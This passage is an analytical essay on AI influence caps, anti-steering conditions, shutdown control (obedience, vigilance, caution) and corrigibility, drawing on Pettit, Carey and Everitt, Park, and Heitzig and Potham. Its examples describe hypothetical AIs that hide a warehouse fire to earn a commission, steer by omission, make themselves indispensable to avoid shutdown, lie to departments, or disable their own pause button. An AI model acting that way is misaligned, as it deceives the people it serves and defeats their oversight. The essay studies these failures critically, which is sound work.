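The philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination sets a stricter test. According to *Digital Domination* (2025), Pettit holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in some of the other's choices "with impunity and at will", even if it never does. A manager whose AI gives fair advice is still dominated if the developer could make the AI favour supplier A and the manager could do nothing about it. To be free in Pettit's sense, the manager needs some power to check the developer, such as access to records of the AI's advice or a practical way to switch to another AI.

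This test applies to the AI's developer at least as much as to the AI. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an AI agent with no ambitions of its own is a perfect instrument for the people who choose its objective, its permitted actions and its data. Even with an obedient AI, actual control would then rest with the people who configure it, and the principal would still have only formal authority.

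### Four combinations of safeguards

In Pettit's terms, an enforced cap reduces the AI's capacity to interfere with a decision, while a condition against steering changes only how the AI uses that capacity.

Suppose the developer earns a commission from supplier A. Without a message from the AI, 60 managers in 100 choose A, and the AI's best sales pitch raises this to 85. Under an anti-steering condition, the AI ignores the commission and reports whatever is accurate and relevant. But it still describes A first, a habit from earlier training, which unintentionally leads 15 more managers in 100 to choose A. The cap allows the AI's message to change the share choosing A by at most 10 percentage points, compared with no message. In the last column, A's factory has burned down, and any manager who hears about the fire chooses B.

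| Safeguards | Choose A on an ordinary day | Choose A after the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 85 | 85 |
| Cap only | 70 | 70 |
| Anti-steering condition only | 75 | 0 |
| Both | 70 | 50 |

With only a cap, the AI still gains from selling A, so it hides the fire and steers towards A as far as the cap allows every time. With only the condition, it reports the fire to everyone, but nothing limits the accidental shift, which could as easily have been 40 points as 15. With both, the accidental shift stays within 10 points, but half the managers still sign with a supplier that can't deliver.

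In this example, adding the condition to a cap does no harm and helps a great deal after the fire. Adding a cap to the condition is a harder choice. It helps on ordinary days and gives some protection if the condition has failed unnoticed and the AI is still selling A. But after the fire, the cap reduces the expected number of bad contracts only if the chance of such a failure is above about 77%, so a firm that trusts the condition even moderately would do better without the cap in an emergency.

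### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) work out what a person needs in order to control whether an AI shuts down. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep someone talking as long as possible. Informally, they want the AI to follow its overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing them. Their formal definition has three conditions.

*Obedience* means that the AI is certain to shut down if the person asks it to. A chatbot would not be obedient if it opened a new window and continued there, or if it had handed its work to another AI that kept running.

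*Vigilance* means the person asks for a shutdown whenever letting the AI continue has a worse expected outcome than stopping it, given the information they have. The AI has to ensure this, for example by not misleading them. A person who stops the AI more often than necessary still counts as vigilant.

*Caution* means that shutting the AI down does no harm on average, compared with a neutral outcome. Without this condition, the AI could make itself indispensable. If it alone knew how to run the firm's payroll, for instance, even a vigilant manager might never switch it off.

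Together, these conditions guarantee that the AI does no harm on average. If continuing would be worse than stopping, the vigilant person asks for a shutdown, the obedient AI complies, and caution makes the shutdown safe.

The informal rule against undue influence has no formal condition of its own. Vigilance covers part of it, because the AI can't use threats or deception to avoid a shutdown that the person ought to request. But Carey and Everitt acknowledge that other manipulation remains possible. An AI could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the result was good overall. It could even manipulate someone into being vigilant. An anti-steering condition would rule out both kinds of manipulation.

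The definition also allows the AI to withhold some warnings. Suppose an AI proposes a hundred plans that look alike to the manager. Ninety-five of them gain £10,000 each and five lose £100,000 each, and the AI knows which are which. The average gain is £4,500, so a manager who approves every plan is vigilant even if the AI never points out the bad ones. If the AI did point them out, the manager could reject them, and the average across all hundred would be £9,500.

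Carey and Everitt also explain why good outcomes don't prove that a person is in control. They describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user says. If it has worked out what the user really wants, it may still shut down exactly when it should. They test for this by asking what would happen if the user's wishes changed, for example if the user wanted only to be obeyed. They prove that an AI passes this test, for all changes that leave the person's vigilance intact, only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance.

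Nayebi's proof that his corrigible AI benefits people also assumes a vigilant overseer. He shows that, in general, an AI can be corrigible but harmful, or beneficial but not corrigible. A corrigible AI's safety therefore depends partly on how well its overseer understands the situation, and a cap on the AI's influence can reduce that understanding.

### When a cap blocks a warning

Suppose an AI has prepared a plan to move a firm's stock to a cheaper warehouse. Flood records in the plan's appendix show that the move isn't worth the risk, but the manager hasn't read them and is 95% likely to approve. A true warning that points to the records would lower the probability of approval to 5%. If a cap limits the AI to changing that probability by 10 percentage points, the AI can lower it only to 85%.

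If moving costs the firm £100,000 on average and staying costs nothing, the expected loss is £5,000 with the full warning and £85,000 under the cap. Under the cap, 80 out of a hundred managers approve a move they would have rejected after a full warning.

Vigilance requires the chance of approving such a plan to be zero. A cap of 0.10 allows this only if the chance started at 10% or less. Even the full warning doesn't meet the requirement, since 5% of managers ignore it. Carey and Everitt defend this strictness by arguing that any lapse leaves some situation in which the person fails to stop a harmful AI.

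The same cap protects a manager who starts with the right answer. If the manager is 5% likely to approve the move and the AI argues for it, the cap keeps the chance of approval at 15% or below. Without the cap, a very persuasive AI might raise it to 95%. A cap therefore preserves much of the manager's first judgement, whether good or bad. It works best when people usually decide well without help, which is also when they least need an adviser.

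### Letting the warning through

If a designer exempted true warnings from the cap, every manager would hear about the floods. But an AI that favours supplier A could then send every true warning about B and none about A.

A narrower exemption could cover only warnings that give people a reason to stop the AI. Carey and Everitt's conditions offer some support for this, since they allow unnecessary shutdowns and require shutdown to be safe. But the exemption would let an AI talk people into switching it off, and a standard list of corrigibility requirements, restated by Nayebi, forbids an AI from seeking its own shutdown. The exemption also wouldn't cover a warning about a plan the manager had made without the AI.

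Alternatively, the AI could ask whether the manager wants to hear something that may change their mind. This respects the manager's right to decide, but the AI still chooses when to ask, and the question itself influences the decision. If the AI rarely asks, the manager can infer from the question that something is wrong with the plan. If it asks all the time, the manager may start saying yes automatically, and the cap will then limit very little.

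Asking the manager to confirm the order would help even less. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI that would sometimes ask for confirmation. In one simple model where people make mistakes 10% of the time, it asks twice before obeying. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the order and both confirmations are all mistaken is one in a thousand. But the warehouse manager hasn't read the flood records, so they will probably say yes every time.

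A third option is to cap pressure, such as emotional appeals and repeated urging, but not facts. The AI could then warn about the floods in plain words. But if factual claims explain most of AI's persuasive advantage, as Hackenburg and colleagues think, this rule could leave much of the AI's influence uncapped. Facts and pressure are also hard to separate. "Nine in ten managers who read these records cancelled the move" is a fact, but it puts social pressure on the reader.

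This option seems the most promising of the three if an anti-steering condition governs which facts the AI selects. The AI would mention the floods because they are relevant, and it could not pile up true facts about A to earn a commission. But the manager's protection would then depend mostly on the condition, which is hard to verify, and the cap would add little.

### Steering by silence

An AI can also steer people by leaving things out. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the party without formal authority chooses which of its findings to report. Suppose five facts favour supplier A and five favour B, and the AI has room to report only three. It can choose from 120 accurate messages, ten of which mention only facts that favour A.

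A rule against lying does not prevent this. Nayebi's formula counts an AI as truthful if every sentence it produces is true, so an AI that never mentions the fire can still count as fully truthful.

A cap may also miss influence that the AI exerts by staying silent. If the baseline is no message, the flood warning has an influence of 90 points and silence has none. If the baseline is an ordinary competent answer, which would mention the floods, silence has an influence of 90 points and the warning has none. The second baseline removes much of the conflict between caps and warnings, but it doesn't help when only the AI has spotted the danger, because an ordinary answer wouldn't mention it.

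Path-specific objectives can remove an AI's motive to steer its principal without giving it a motive to keep the principal informed. Carey and Everitt find this problem in *causal indifference*, a path-specific objective under which the AI plans as if it could not affect whether a person orders a shutdown. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) similarly draws on Aghion and Tirole to argue that designers of an off switch also have to consider whether the AI has a reason to share the information people need to use it.

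An anti-steering condition therefore needs to come with a duty to inform, although whoever decides which information is relevant can also steer decisions. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still give final approval.

### Who sets the limit?

Park studies a limit that AI companies already set, usually without their customers knowing exactly where it lies. Training makes a model favour certain recommendations, and customers can change those only so far by rewriting prompts or reorganising their work. Park treats the room for change as a budget, measured in relative entropy from the model's default behaviour. If a model recommends option B 90% of the time, lowering that to 50% takes at least 0.7 bits. The minimum rises to 2.3 bits if the model starts at 99%, and to about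 4 if it starts at 99.9%.

This budget limits what the AI recommends, not what the manager chooses, but it still affects the manager's authority because it determines which advice the manager can get. Park tested models on 20 decisions with two options each. After this kind of training, Meta's Llama was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the context gave it a legitimate reason to. Leading commercial models were at least as rigid.

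Tightening Park's budget to prevent harmful recommendations also rules out some legitimate ones, just as a cap on influence can block warnings.

An AI company that caps its own product's influence has a conflict of interest if it earns money when people follow the product's advice. An employer may want staff to follow the AI because that is faster than having them decide for themselves. Users know best how much help they want, but the AI could influence their choice of cap because it talks to them. A regulator is more independent but can't foresee every situation in which the AI will be used. One possible compromise is for an outside body to set the highest permitted cap and let users choose a lower one.

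*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises a similar issue about an AI's goals. An AI that accepts new goals from its overseers might accept ones that serve a few private interests, so somebody has to decide who may change the goals, through which channels, and in what ways. A cap requires the same decisions, and under Pettit's test the manager should be able to challenge them. If the developer can loosen the cap without telling anyone, the manager depends on the developer's goodwill, even if the developer never loosens it.

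### Consenting to more influence

Suppose a manager wants to raise the cap from 10 points to 25. Refusing would override the authority that the cap is meant to protect, since adults can normally choose how far to rely on an adviser. But the AI may have influenced the manager's choice to raise the cap.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30% of managers would agree to a 25-point cap without any pressure from the AI, and that 30% of those would later agree to 50 points. An AI that pushes as far as its current cap allows could raise the first figure to 40% and the second to 55%. The share of managers who end up at 50 points would then rise from 9% to 22%, even though the AI never exceeded its limit.

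Such consent can still be valid. Patients often agree to rely on a doctor partly because that doctor has won their trust, and few people would call their consent invalid for that reason alone. A better test is whether the manager would still agree after some time away from the AI and a conversation with someone who has no stake in the answer. A system could apply this test by letting managers lower the cap immediately but making them wait before raising it.

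The waiting period might have to be long. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of AI's effect on attitudes had disappeared after 5 to 10 months, but their results don't show whether a week would be enough. A wait would also do little about slow changes in values, which may well outlast it. And if the manager needs a higher cap to hear about the floods, the wait could make the warning come too late.

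Before first using the AI, the manager could instead choose the rules for raising the cap. The AI would not have influenced that choice, but the manager would know little about how useful its advice is. Either arrangement gives people less control over the AI now so that they keep more control over their own decisions later.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Giving an AI the right goal might reduce the need for separate limits. Potham and Harms want its single overriding goal to be empowering its principal, because an AI with other goals may have a reason to resist correction. It should show what they call "unconditional deference", accepting shutdown, modification and new goals without resistance, deception or manipulation. It should also volunteer its uncertainties and possible flaws. In their example, a principal tells the AI to maximise a company's profits, and the AI asks about the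 timescale, any limits on its methods, and whether to flag harm to others.

An AI that really had this goal would mention the floods, since a manager who doesn't know about them can't correct the plan. It would also have no commission to earn. A strict cap on influence could make such an AI worse at empowering its principal.

The approach gives a great deal of power to whoever the principal is. In one of Potham and Harms's training examples, an AI refuses to write Holocaust denial and offers accurate history instead. They class this as a failure of corrigibility because the AI is pursuing something other than the principal's power to correct it. So they also call for checks on who can be a principal, outside oversight, and technical limits that block certain harmful actions whatever the principal orders.

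Some critics argue that unconditional deference invites manipulation. If an AI has to obey every order but prefers some outcomes to others, it can get its way by influencing which orders people give. Following orders well also requires a detailed understanding of the person giving them, and the AI could use that understanding to steer that person. To an observer, the AI would seem to be obeying the person's decisions.

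This objection is serious for an AI that learned obedience but kept other preferences, which imperfect training could easily produce. It is weaker against the AI that Potham and Harms describe, which has no competing goal and whose deference rules out manipulation. They propose experiments to test whether training can produce such an AI, but their paper reports no results.

The critics would make obedience conditional, so that the AI accepts a correction only if its designers, properly informed, would have intended it. Talking the principal into an order would not be enough, because the order would also have to pass this test. But the AI would apply the test itself, so it would decide which corrections counted even though the principal kept the formal right to correct it. Carey and Everitt describe a similar weakness in systems that learn what people want and try to provide it. If such a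 system starts with mistaken assumptions, it may ignore the instructions that should correct them.

### Maximising human power

Heitzig and Potham would have an AI increase people's power in general, without trying to learn what each person wants. They measure a person's power by how many goals the person could achieve, giving extra weight to reliable success. With the weighting they prefer, the formula is

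power = log₂ Σ (chance of achieving each goal)².

A manager who is certain to get whichever of two suppliers they want has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. If the AI steers the manager into choosing supplier A whatever the manager wants, only one goal is achievable and the manager's power falls to log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The AI therefore has a reason to avoid this kind of steering. But this measure of power counts every possible goal, whether or not the manager has it. Changing what the manager wants doesn't in itself change the score, so the AI has no direct reason to do it or avoid it.

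In a small simulated world, an AI trained on this objective learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the person's way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Heitzig and Potham also calculate that it would limit how many options it offers, because people make more mistakes when they have many to choose from. This is sensible, but it leaves the AI to decide which options the person gets.

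The paper acknowledges that the AI might give people false beliefs about one another if the truth would leave them less able to achieve their goals. For example, two departments might each hoard a scarce part because they expect the other to do so. The AI could increase both departments' power by falsely telling each that the other had agreed to share. It might also disable its own pause button if it judged that it greatly increased people's power.

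Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether to call it undesirable when an AI leaves people unable to pause it or lies to them, since it would do so only when this increases total human power. But a principal who can't pause the AI, or who acts on its lies, has lost real authority over it. They suggest a penalty for false beliefs about other people's behaviour. To discourage dependence, they would also make the AI assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or even against human power. The AI would then have a reason to keep people able to manage without it.

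Heitzig and Potham (2026) revise the measure in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* and derive it from a list of desirable properties. They expect corrigibility to emerge from this objective without a separate rule, but leave a fuller experimental test to a companion paper.

### Gentle steering for society's benefit

Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* argues for some deliberate influence. It argues that an AI should sometimes act to benefit people other than its user, even if this makes it slightly less helpful. One of its examples is a financial adviser who suggests that a client could leave money to charity and explains the tax implications. As AI systems take on more work, many small acts like this could greatly benefit society.

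The article acknowledges that companies could use such behaviour to impose their own values or to turn public opinion against regulation. It therefore argues that the aims of this behaviour should be uncontroversial and public. It suggests that users as a group might choose AI models that gently steer everyone towards cooperation, because each user would benefit from how the models steered the others.

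This is a reasonable argument for some shared rules, but agreement among users in general isn't consent from the person the AI is steering. Gentle influence can also add up. If an AI advises a million people on their wills and raises the share who give to charity by 2 percentage points, 20,000 more wills will include a gift, and some of the heirs may object. A low cap on influence would suit this kind of steering better than it suits warnings, since the client loses little if the AI doesn't press the point.

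A strict anti-steering condition would forbid the AI from choosing its words to increase donations. The AI could still mention donating if that was relevant to the client's question. Forethought would allow more than this, as long as the AI says that it has an opinion and explains it. The client can then discount the opinion.

Deliberate steering also makes dangerous behaviour harder to recognise. If an AI that is supposed to have no agenda keeps nudging officials towards deploying more powerful AI, investigators have a clear sign that something is wrong. But an AI trained to promote society's interests may do the same because it believes that rapid deployment is good for everyone. Forethought acknowledges this drawback. It suggests, among other things, giving these aims to AI models that the public uses but keeping them out of some of the models that companies use to build and test new AI,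 where hidden steering could do the most damage.
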